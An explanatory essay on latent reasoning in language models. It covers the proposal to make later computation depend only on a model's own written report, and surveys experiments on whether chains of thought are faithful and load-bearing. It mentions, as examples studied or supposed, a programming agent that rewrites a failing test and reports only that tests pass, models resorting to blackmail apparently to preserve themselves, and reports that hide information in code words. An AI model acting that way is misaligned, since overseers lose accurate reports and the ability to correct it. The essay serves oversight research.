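# Making a language model's later computation depend on its own reports

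## Hidden reasoning, written reasoning and reports

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, one short piece at a time. To answer a hard question, it usually needs several intermediate results. It can write these out before it answers, as a *chain of thought*, or keep them in its *hidden states*, the vectors of numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Multi-step reasoning in hidden states, without words, is called *latent reasoning* or "neuralese". Because people can't read hidden states the way they read a chain of thought, they can learn what the model did in latent reasoning only by analysing the numbers or by asking the model for a *self-report* ("report" for short), its own written account of its reasoning.

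Asking a model for a report is easy, but what the model does next normally doesn't depend on its answer. Some designs make the report the only input to the model's later steps. A useless report then makes the model perform worse, and the hope is that training will produce useful reports that people can also read. Whether that hope is sound depends a good deal on what passes from one step of a model to the next.

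### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on latent reasoning and AI safety, describes how these models generate text. The model turns each token of the input into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, mixing in information from other positions in the text. The model projects the last vector of the top layer onto the vocabulary, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats on the longer text.

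The vectors inside the stack are called hidden states. The number of layers limits how many operations can run one after another in a single cycle. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, counts 470 serial operations for Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers and five serial operations per layer. Longer computations need several cycles, and results have to be passed from one cycle to the next.

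One route is the sampled token. Suppose the text so far ends in "10 × 3 =" and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.9. The program samples "30", and the next cycle receives the same token it would have received if the probability had been 0.4. The text doesn't record the alternatives, their probabilities, or whatever else the hidden state held. A token carries roughly as much information as one of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state vector, but a person can read and change it.

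The other route is the *KV cache*. In every layer, the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's hidden state. These do not change when later tokens are added, so the program stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them. When the model processes a later token, each layer compares that token with the stored keys and mixes in the values that belong to the best matches. Later computation therefore depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens as well as on the tokens themselves.

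Through the cache, layer 20 can use what layer 19 produced at earlier tokens, but never what layer 60 produced. Each step in a hidden chain of reasoning must therefore happen in a higher layer than the last, and the chain ends at the top layer. To continue it, the model has to write a token, which is fed back in at the first layer. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that long serial reasoning in a transformer must pass through its chain of thought. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that unreadable thinking can still span the whole text, provided it stays shallow.

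A *text bottleneck* is a point in a computation where only a limited amount of text passes on. The essay borrows a looser, quantitative version from the researcher Fabien Roger, under which a system has text bottlenecks if every path of more than 100,000 heavy serial operations passes through some format that humans can understand, such as tokens. The essay prefers a limit of 10,000. Roger's definition requires that people can understand the text, but not that the text is a faithful account of anything.

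### One sum, with and without words

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a school math problem that is useful for comparison. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku. How long does she take to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus?

A model with a written chain of thought might write "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70" and then the answer, 70. Both products are already in its input when it does the addition. If the model relies on what it wrote, which models sometimes do not, changing the 40 to 50 before the addition should change the answer to 80.

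Latent reasoning skips the steps of projecting the hidden state onto the vocabulary and sampling a token. In Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", the top-layer hidden state at one position becomes the input vector at the next, replacing the usual token vector. A special marker opens the latent phase, a fixed number of these vectors follows (six in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments), and a second marker returns the model to ordinary writing, where it produces "70". Because each vector re-enters at the bottom layer, as a token's vector does, the model can make another pass through its layers without writing a token. The argument that long reasoning must appear as text therefore no longer applies.

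Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps and replaces them with latent vectors, one stage at a time, until no written steps remain. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training scores only the readable output and sets no target for the vectors. A related design, CODI, trains a model that writes its steps alongside the latent one and aligns the two models' hidden states at a key token. It also passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

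Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model in each of these ways on arithmetic problems like Carmen's. The model got 30.1% right when it answered immediately, 59.4% with written steps, 35.7% with Coconut and 56.0% with CODI. The latent versions used less than half as many tokens as the written one.

They also projected each vector onto the vocabulary and listed the highest-ranked tokens. On Carmen's problem, in a Coconut version of the small model GPT-2, 3 and 10 ranked near the top in the first vector, and 30 ranked first in the second. In a later vector, 5 and 8 ranked near the top, and 40 ranked first in the next one. The last vector gave 70. Depending on the model, the researchers recovered the textbook steps in up to 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, but less often when the answer was wrong. On two sets of logic puzzles, removing the latent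 phase entirely rarely changed the answer, so the latent vectors mostly had little effect.

So researchers can examine latent reasoning without relying on a model's reports, at least in small models that learned from textbook steps. How far this applies to larger models is doubtful. *Reflections on Neuralese* points out that latent vectors are worth having only where they hold information that projection and sampling would discard, and projecting them onto the vocabulary cannot recover that information.

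### What leading models do in late 2026

The leading deployed models still reason mainly in text. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, says that existing frontier models write their ideas down in English in a "scratchpad". The programmer Armin Ronacher says that reasoning traces, which the model produces before its final answer, "really are just text".

The qualification "mainly" is needed because of Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release at the start of September 2026. *The Information* reported then that OpenAI had built it with "recurrent depth", which means that some layers run repeatedly before the model produces a token. Chen and colleagues class such methods as "vertical" because they add computation at a single token, whereas Coconut works "horizontally" along the sequence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of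 Astra's reasoning therefore never appears in natural language. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The only figure Pachocki gave, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), was that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in one step. If so, Astra must still write down much of its work on a hard problem. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself.

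Models are also doing a growing share of their work without words for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, also reason better without written steps. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that make monitoring possible as weakening. These changes fall short of a deployed Coconut, but they mean that a growing part of what models do would have to be found out by some means other than the chain of thought, and self-reports are an obvious candidate.

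### A report that nothing reads

Suppose the latent model has answered 70, and a user asks how it got there. It writes, "I added 30 minutes for the crosswords to 40 minutes for the sudokus." This report may well be true, but it would be false if the hidden computation had instead paired the three crosswords with three sudokus, making three lots of 15 minutes, or 45, and then added 25 for the five remaining sudokus.

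The error has no consequences, since the answer is correct and already given. If the conversation continues, later steps can still use the hidden states of the original computation in the KV cache instead of relying on the explanation. Training doesn't correct the error either, as long as the trainers score only answers. The model's explanation mostly follows the human explanations in its training text, which usually describe the textbook method, and a model can produce such an explanation from the question and the answer alone. Another remark in the discussion of *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes the general problem: a textual "transcript" of a process of thinking need not be faithful, and it "doesn't screen off earlier thinking from later thinking", meaning that the earlier thinking still influences the later thinking by paths that bypass the transcript.

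If an error in a report has no consequences, there is less reason to believe the report, though it may still be true. Trainers could try to reward true reports directly, but they would need to know which route the hidden computation took, which is what they wanted to learn from the report.

### Erasing everything but the report

The proposal is to make later computation depend on the report by erasing everything else before the next step. The model reasons in hidden states for a stretch, called a *segment*, and then writes a report. The program deletes the segment's latent vectors and its KV cache. It also has to delete the cache entries for the report's own tokens, because the model computed those with access to the hidden reasoning and they may hold traces of it. The next segment starts from the report's text alone, which the model processes again from scratch.

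The *writer* is the computation that produces the report, and the *reader* is the later computation that receives it. Both may run on the same weights. A *side route* is any way for information to reach the reader other than through the report.

Suppose the writer works out how long Carmen's crosswords took, and the reader works out the time for her sudokus and the total. If the report is "The crosswords took 30 minutes", the reader can add 40 and get 70. If it is "The crosswords took 45 minutes", the reader gets 85. If it is "Good progress so far", the reader can't work out the total unless it can still see the original question and multiply 10 by 3 again.

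A bad report now harms the model's later work, but this improves reports only if training responds to it. Training usually does so through *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward typically depends only on the final outcome. Developers already train written reasoning this way. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), results from mid-2023 convinced OpenAI that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. Once the program erases everything except the report, rewarding a correct total also reinforces the report that made it possible, so nobody has to grade the report itself.

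Reinforcement learning favours any text that raises the reward, however, including text that means nothing to a person. If "zebra" reliably led the reader to 30, "zebra" would do. A common restraint is the *KL penalty*, which punishes the model for moving away from the text that a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself, would write. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

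where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over texts that the model writes, of log(π(text) / π_ref(text)). If the model writes "30" with probability 0.9 where the reference gives it 0.5, that token adds log(1.8), about 0.6. If it writes "zebra" with probability 0.9 where the reference gives it 0.001, the token adds log(900), about 6.8. Developers mostly use the penalty to keep training stable, as Chen and colleagues note, but here it also makes private codes expensive. It does little against falsehood. "The crosswords took 45 minutes" is perfectly ordinary English.

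### The argument for the proposal

The argument that such a design would inform an overseer (a person or monitoring program that reads the reports) depends on four premises.

1. Nothing reaches the later steps from the hidden reasoning except the report.
2. The later steps do well only if they receive certain information from that reasoning.
3. The report carries this information in the ordinary meaning of its words.
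4. The information includes what an overseer wants to know.

If all four premises hold, a report that helps the later steps also informs the overseer. When the later steps do well, they must have received the information (premise 2). It can only have reached them through the report (premise 1), where anyone who understands the words can find it (premise 3), and it is worth finding (premise 4). The reasoning is valid, which I think is uncontroversial, so any doubt has to be about the premises.

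The system's design determines whether anything besides the report reaches the later computation. A designer can delete a cache and confirm that it is gone. Agents that use computers are harder to isolate, because a file the writer saved in one segment may still be on the disk in the next.

How much the later steps need from the report depends on the task. When Carmen's question is still in the context, they need almost nothing, and an empty report does little harm. They depend more on the report when the hidden work was long or drew on material that the reader cannot see.

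Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* quotes a reasonable argument from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that words in a chain of thought should keep roughly their ordinary meanings. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and to do this well they have to use words roughly as people do. The argument is weaker for a model that does most of its reasoning without words. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warn that such models might drift away from human patterns of thought because human text no longer constrains their reasoning. *Reflections on Neuralese* goes further and doubts that most latent vectors can be expressed compactly and faithfully in natural language. If they can't, a writer under pressure to be useful has some reason to use words outside their ordinary meanings.

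No amount of erasing can ensure that the reader needs the same information the overseer wants. The reader of Carmen's report needs the number 30 but not an account of how the writer got it. Similarly, if a programming agent's first segment made a failing test pass by rewriting the test, the second segment may need only "All tests now pass" to carry on, while the overseer would want to know about the rewriting.

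## What it means for later steps to depend on a report

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about cause and effect. Premise 1 is that the hidden reasoning reaches the later steps only through the report, and premise 2 is that the success of those steps depends on the report. Experiments can test both premises once "reaches" and "depends on" have exact definitions.

### The report as the only channel

Let H be the hidden history of a segment: the latent vectors, the KV cache and anything else the writer computed on the way. Let R be the report, V whatever else the reader is meant to see, such as an instruction, and Y the reader's output. The report is the only channel if

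Y ⊥ H | R, V

or in words, if Y is independent of H given R and V. Someone who already knew R and V could not predict Y any better by also learning H.

A causal graph has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the intended design, one arrow runs from H to R, one from R to Y, and one from V to Y. A side route is an arrow or chain of arrows from H to Y that bypasses R. If V includes a file that the writer saved, hidden reasoning can affect Y through the file while the formula still holds, because the formula compares only cases with the same V. Anything the writer could alter should therefore count as part of the report rather than V, and the overseer has to read it too.

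The condition also limits how much can pass. Where it holds, the output cannot carry more information about the hidden history than the report does:

I(H; Y | V) ≤ I(H; R | V)

Suppose the writer has followed four letters through a series of swaps among four boxes, and the reader must name the final arrangement without having seen the swaps. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, a reader that is always right must have received at least log₂ 24 bits, or about 4.6, from the report. The calculation doesn't show whether the ordinary meaning of the words carried those bits.

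A report can be the only channel without being load-bearing. A reader that answers "70" whatever it receives satisfies the formula trivially. For the report to be load-bearing, changing its content must change what the reader does:

P(Y | do(R = r), V) ≠ P(Y | do(R = r′), V)

for some reports r and r′ with different content. Here do(R = r) means that an experimenter sets the report to r instead of leaving it to the writer. Watching normal runs is not enough, because the hidden history can cause both the report and the answer. "The crosswords took 30 minutes" will go together with the answer 70 whether or not the reader uses the sentence.

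### Five properties that can come apart

Being load-bearing is only one of several properties that a useful report might have, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Property | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Influential (load-bearing) | Changing its content changes the reader's output | Edit the report |
| Necessary | The reader does worse without it | Delete the report |
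| Sufficient | The reader does as well as it could from the full history | Give another reader the full history |
| Accurate | Its ordinary meaning truly describes the earlier reasoning | Compare it with the hidden computation |
| Readable | People can get from its ordinary meaning what the reader gets from it | Reword it, or have a person work from it |

Carmen's puzzles, three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, show that a report can have some of these properties without others. If the reader can see the question and the report gives 45 minutes for the crosswords, the reader may trust it and answer 85, even though it would have worked out 70 without the report. That report is influential but not necessary. The report "I multiplied 10 by 3 and got 30" is sufficient for the rest of the problem, but it is inaccurate if the hidden computation added 10 three times.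 A code word such as "zebra" can be influential, necessary and sufficient when the writer and reader share the code, but a person would learn nothing from it.

Manipulating the report can settle every row in the table except accuracy. The reader's behaviour depends on the report's content, so the same content has the same effect whether or not it correctly describes how the writer reached its conclusion.

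Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn some of these comparisons into scores. They measure the probability that a model gives its own answer after its chain of thought, and again after a change to the chain. For necessity they remove the chain altogether:

Necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without)

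If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is about 0.88. If it stays at 0.9, the score is 0. A second score measures the effect of replacing the chain with one of the same length from an unrelated task, to check whether any text would have worked as well. A third measures the effect of replacing it with another model's paraphrase. Low necessity suggests that the model could have reached its answer without the reasoning it wrote. A large drop after paraphrasing suggests that the answer depends on something in the wording beyond its meaning.

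### Side routes and how to close them

Information most often bypasses a report through the original question, which later steps can still read. To prevent this, the designer has to leave the question out of the reader's prompt. The designer can rarely leave out all of it, since the reader of Carmen's report has to know that eight sudokus remain. The designer can split the task so that the reader sees only the second half, or require the report to restate whatever is still relevant. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) uses the second approach, with a training method that makes all information from the question pass through the written reasoning before it reaches the answer.

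A system may also keep recent text alongside the report, for example the last few messages word for word. If the designer drops this text, the reader loses exact wording it may need, such as an error message. The designer can instead keep the text and count it as part of the report, which gives the overseer more to read.

If a model reasons only in text, a designer who deletes its KV cache can restore it, apart from rounding differences, by recomputing it from the same full text, because the tokens and the weights determine the cache. If the sequence also included latent vectors, the cache depends on numbers that no text records, and recomputing it from the report discards them.

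Saved files are harder to deal with, and so are tool outputs, because a writer can change a setting that alters what a later command returns. The designer can start the reader on a machine restored to its earlier state, but when the files are the product of the work, as in programming, this discards the work. The designer must then pass the files on, log every change and require the overseer to inspect them.

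Knowledge in shared weights can't be removed. The weights don't change during a run, so they hold no information about this particular segment, and the formula above treats them as a constant. But they let the reader guess what the writer probably found, which makes the report less necessary. Experimenters avoid this by using content that no model could know in advance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), for example, built lookup problems from made-up names in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* Using a different model as the reader removes shared habits, but most models know much the same facts.

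An experimenter can check fairly directly for routes the designer has overlooked by giving the same report to two readers, one in the original system after all the deletions and one on a clean machine, and running each many times. If the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance, something besides the report reached the reader in the original system. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a leak may matter only on tasks that the experimenter did not try.

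### Four ways to change a text

Most experiments on whether models use what they write involve ordinary chains of thought, where the model can see the question and all earlier steps. The experimenters change the text, and the model recomputes its hidden states from the changed version. These experiments therefore can't show whether a cache leaks information, but they show how much a model relies on a text when it has other information to draw on, which bears on premise 2.

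Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the standard tests with a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased the chain, and replaced it with dots. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three tasks where cutting it mattered least, all science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Without a chain, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but 28% of the algebra. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains. According to Xin's later study, discussed below, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that a version of this measure of dependence, corrected for models' bias toward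 certain answer choices, mostly followed accuracy.

Deleting a single step is a weak test of whether later steps depend on it, because chains of thought repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or altering one step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, since the model could recover the answer from the other steps. The model can also restate the deleted content later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore regenerated the text until an idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. They used a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Sentences that laid out the plan were harder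 to remove and affected the decision more.

Swapping in text from another run avoids some of these problems. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to pick the wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied increasingly long parts of it into a prompt that had no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The text alone was therefore enough to carry the hint's influence, even though it never mentioned the hint.

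The natural replacement for a report is one from a similar problem with one number changed. If the crosswords take 12 minutes each instead of 10, an honest report gives 36 minutes, and a reader that uses it in the question about Carmen's sudokus should answer 76. If the reader answers 70, it got the 30 minutes from somewhere else, either through a path that bypasses the report or by doing the multiplication again.

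### A reader that can redo the work

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) study how often readers redo the work. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. In one example, the altered step has someone buying 7 apples instead of the 3 in the problem. The model can continue with the right number without mentioning the error, point out the error and correct it, or follow the altered step to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu call this last outcome error propagation.

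They used three collections of questions: GSM8K, which consists of school math word problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, errors propagated 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order. (A sentence in the paper's introduction has the chain becoming load-bearing as accuracy rises, but the results run the other way.)

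| Model | GSM8K: accuracy / propagation | MMLU: accuracy / propagation | BBH: accuracy / propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Jia and Mu point out that the kind of edit might explain the difference in the raw comparison, because they changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false arguments on the other two. However, false claims inserted into GSM8K solutions still propagated only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic propagated 64.5% of the time. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. The kind of edit still mattered a lot on the multistep arithmetic problems, where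 false arguments propagated only 18.6% of the time.

The cleanest evidence probably comes from within MMLU, where the format and the edits were the same throughout. The propagation rate there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". The BBH figure is less certain. When people labelled a random sample by hand, propagation on BBH was 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The hand-labelled rate was still higher than those for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). Accuracy alone doesn't predict the rate. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH were about equally accurate, but Gemma followed the altered step three times as often. DeepSeek, which had learned from a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, rarely followed altered steps on any benchmark.

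On GSM8K, the written steps had almost no effect on the answer because the model could see the question. Jia and Mu argue that forcing the model to continue, instead of asking it for the answer in a new turn, keeps it from deriving the answer afresh. But the question was still in its context, and in their own example of a correction, the model cites the problem as its reason for rejecting the false number. Their judge, another language model, classed 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations as silent bypass, meaning that the model avoided the error without commenting on the altered step. The split between silent bypass and correction depended heavily on the judge's instructions, but the share of runs that avoided the error, about 96%, did not.

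In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model reading it. They disturbed a chain of thought 30% of the way through and had either the same model or a different one finish it. The score was the share of problems on which most of eight attempts ended correctly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% when it continued its own disturbed chains and 67.1% when it continued those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B continued the smaller model's chains, it scored 97.1%. When the model finishing the chain could see the question, its own ability mattered far more than which model had written the text it received.

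Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found nearly the opposite with the question equally visible. In the task with four letters and four boxes, the model writes down the full arrangement after every swap, and Xin replaces one arrangement with a different valid one. Every later state is then known, so Xin can check whether the model's answer follows exactly from the false arrangement. Among the Qwen3 models, the answer did so 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. None of the 25 models tested returned to the true sequence more than 6% of the time.

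The difference is in how much work it would take to repair the error. A wrong number in a word problem conflicts with something a few lines up, and the model can correct it with one multiplication. When an arrangement of letters is wrong, the model has nothing nearby to check it against and would have to repeat every swap from the beginning to find the mistake. Without written steps, the capable models solved only 4.1% of problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing. The smallest models mostly lost track and ended up with some third arrangement, so their low score doesn't show that they reasoned independently.

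This also explains why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depend less on their chains. A larger model can do without the text on tasks it can solve without writing, but it follows the text more reliably on tasks it can't. As models improve, they can solve more tasks without writing. On problems with two swaps, the accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 models without written steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Xin's models went up to 14 billion parameters and had their extended reasoning mode switched off, so a leading model in late 2026 can presumably solve considerably harder problems without written steps.

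In the designs in question, the reader can redo even more work without writing it down. Xin's models could redo the swaps silently only in the computation between one token and the next, whereas a reader that reasons in latent vectors has a whole segment. If it can see the question, it may be able to repeat work that no ordinary model could repeat without writing, so it could ignore a report that an ordinary model would depend on. Premise 2 is safest when the reader lacks the inputs to the earlier work, and less safe when the only obstacle is the length of the work.

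### The commitment boundary

Not every part of a chain of thought matters, even when the chain as a whole does. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each sentence, added a phrase that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the model's confidence in that answer. They kept only chains that clearly improved on answering immediately. Confidence typically stayed low, then jumped to about its final level in a single sentence. In the median chain from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was 4.6 times the second largest.

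The commitment boundary is the sentence after which the answer a model would give no longer changes. In gemma-4-26B it came after only 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the task, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The model often continued with "wait" and other signs of doubt past this point, without any change in the answer it would have given.

In a second test, on competition mathematics, the researchers changed numbers either before or after the boundary. When they changed 20% of the numbers before it, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of the runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. However, when the researchers altered the later part, the model could still read the intact earlier part, but when they altered the earlier part, they removed the rest. Some of the gap could therefore come from the model having a clean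 copy of the work, rather than from it having already settled on its answer.

It is unclear how general the pattern is. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared truncation points across 56 combinations of model and benchmark. On simple tasks, late steps that seemed empty were padding, but on tasks with a lot of computation, cutting at such a step removed work that the model still needed. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the task. They also warn that the later steps may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as preparing for a follow-up question.

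How much of a report the reader needs depends on where the writer stops. If the writer has in effect found the answer before the segment ends, the reader needs only the result. In "I worked out the crosswords first, checked the total twice, and it comes to 70", the reader may use only the 70. A test that replaces the whole report would find strong dependence but wouldn't show that it comes from the number alone. Testing each statement separately would show this, although redundancy between statements can hide dependence.

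### Strange text, and the use of meaning

When an altered text leads to a worse answer, the model reading it may have lost information, but it may also do worse because the text is unlike any it normally sees. Lanham and colleagues suspected the second explanation when rows of dots, which should have been harmless, lowered accuracy on some tasks.

Inserted text that seems out of place can bias a test of dependence in either direction, and Macar and colleagues found a case in which it hides dependence. They inserted sentences meant to deter a model from blackmail, some written by hand, some taken from other models and some from the same model's other runs. These had almost no effect, while sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had itself produced at that point had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the blackmail. The sentences from elsewhere often seemed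 out of place, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them.

Models are nevertheless poor at recognising such edits when asked. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models were only modestly better than chance at detecting changes, and without a warning they were at chance. When told that one step had been added and asked to find it, they located an irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. Their success rates for a paraphrased or missing step were in the low single digits. Deliberate resistance to an experiment is therefore a minor concern with these models, but a text can disrupt a model's reasoning even when the model cannot report that anything is wrong with the text.

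Even when an ordinary-looking text clearly affects a model's later steps, we may not know what in the text caused the effect. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied models that choose movements from images and instructions. It first replaced the written reasoning with a fixed text and found that decisions changed. The model might just have copied words like "turn right", so a second experiment kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only its conclusion about direction. That is a better test, although a model that copied only the last direction word would be affected in the same way.

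In a stronger design, the altered text doesn't contain the predicted answer, so the model can't copy it. Xin's swaps meet this condition when several more swaps follow the false arrangement, and so do Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems. Each of these problems takes two to six lookups, and each step names an entity that the model must look up to reach the next. If the experimenters change the name in one step, the model has to look up what follows from the new name, which leads to a different final answer that they know in advance. Qwen3-4B's answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases.

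Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also made the change inside the model. They left the written name alone but replaced its hidden states in one layer with those from a run with a different name. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, against about 11% when they put the same states at a random position. The gap between this method and text editing was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points, and they conclude that scores from text editing are upper bounds. Some of the gap may instead arise because replacing one layer leaves the original name in the text and in the layers below. The issue mostly disappears for a reader that starts from a report alone, because all its hidden states come from the text, so editing the text changes exactly what it receives.

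Paraphrasing a report is meant to change its wording while keeping its meaning, but it can also change its tone. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same after paraphrasing, which was evidence against a code hidden in the wording. Von Recum and colleagues, working with nine newer reasoning models, found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of their other interventions, including false facts and unrelated text. They had checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand for changes in meaning. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt. Normally about 15% of the sentences in a chain express doubt, but after a paraphrase only about 8% of the following sentences did. When the paraphrase came early, the chains of four out of five models also shrank by about 60%. The models had adopted the confident tone and stopped checking their work. Their answers thus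 depended on tone, which was neither part of the text's content nor a code, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is not enough to show that a report contains hidden information.

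## Training a model to answer from its written reasoning alone

In most of the experiments so far, the model could still see the question, so it could ignore its written reasoning or repair it. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Scott Viteri and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published in revised form in 2026) describes a method that deletes the question before the model answers. The model reads the question, writes a chain of thought, and then has to answer from that text alone. Reinforcement learning favours the chains that make the right answer easiest to predict. Reasoning in ordinary text is an easier case than reasoning in hidden vectors, but the method tests whether training can make a text contain the information required for the next step.

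### The writer and the reader

In a Markov process, the future depends on the present state and not on how the process arrived there. A Markovian language model has a set of observations (texts it receives or has to predict), a set of states (texts it writes for itself), a starting state s₁, and two functions:

u(s′ | o, s), the probability of writing the new state s′ after observing o in state s

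π(o | s), the probability of the next observation o, given the state alone

Viteri and colleagues call u the state-update function and π the policy. In the terms used earlier, u is the writer and π is the reader. The name "policy" may confuse readers who know reinforcement learning, where it usually means the part that chooses what to do, which here is u.

For a question with one answer, the observations are the question q and the answer. The starting state is a short instruction to work through the problem within a given number of tokens, and the new state is the chain of thought (CoT). One transformer, L, does both jobs:

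ln u(CoT | q, s₁) = Σᵢ ln L(CoTᵢ | q, s₁, earlier CoT tokens)

ln π(answer | CoT) = Σᵢ ln L(answerᵢ | CoT, earlier answer tokens)

The question appears only in the formula for u. To compute π, the model reprocesses the chain of thought without any hidden state from when it could see the question, so Premise 1 holds by construction. In principle the model could replace its state many times, but in these experiments it did so only once.

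If the reader could see the question, it might learn to predict the answer from that, and training would then raise the score without improving the text. Removing the question also makes premise 2 hold, because a reader with no question and no useful text can only guess. Viteri and colleagues compare the arrangement to an autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Here the text acts as the narrow layer, and it is limited to 100 tokens for GSM8K and 50 for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

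### The reward, and why it needs two gradient terms

The reward for a chain of thought is

R = ln π(answer | CoT) − ln π′(answer | CoT′)

where "answer" is the correct answer from the dataset. The primes mark a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own chain, CoT′, for the same question and predicts the answer from that. A reward of 0 means that training has gained nothing on this question, and a reward of 2.3 means that the right answer has become ten times as probable. Because the reward is based on a probability, a chain that gets the reader halfway earns partial credit, which it would not get from a right-or-wrong score.

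In an ordinary autoencoder, *backpropagation* determines how to adjust the weights. A small change in an early weight slightly changes the numbers in the narrow layer, which slightly changes the error at the end, and the chain rule of calculus gives the size of the effect. This does not work through sampled text, because text is made of whole tokens. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the text exactly as it was and occasionally swaps one word for another, so the derivative of the text with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the points where the text changes.

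The probability of each text does change smoothly, however. The average reward for a question is a sum over all the chains c that the model might write:

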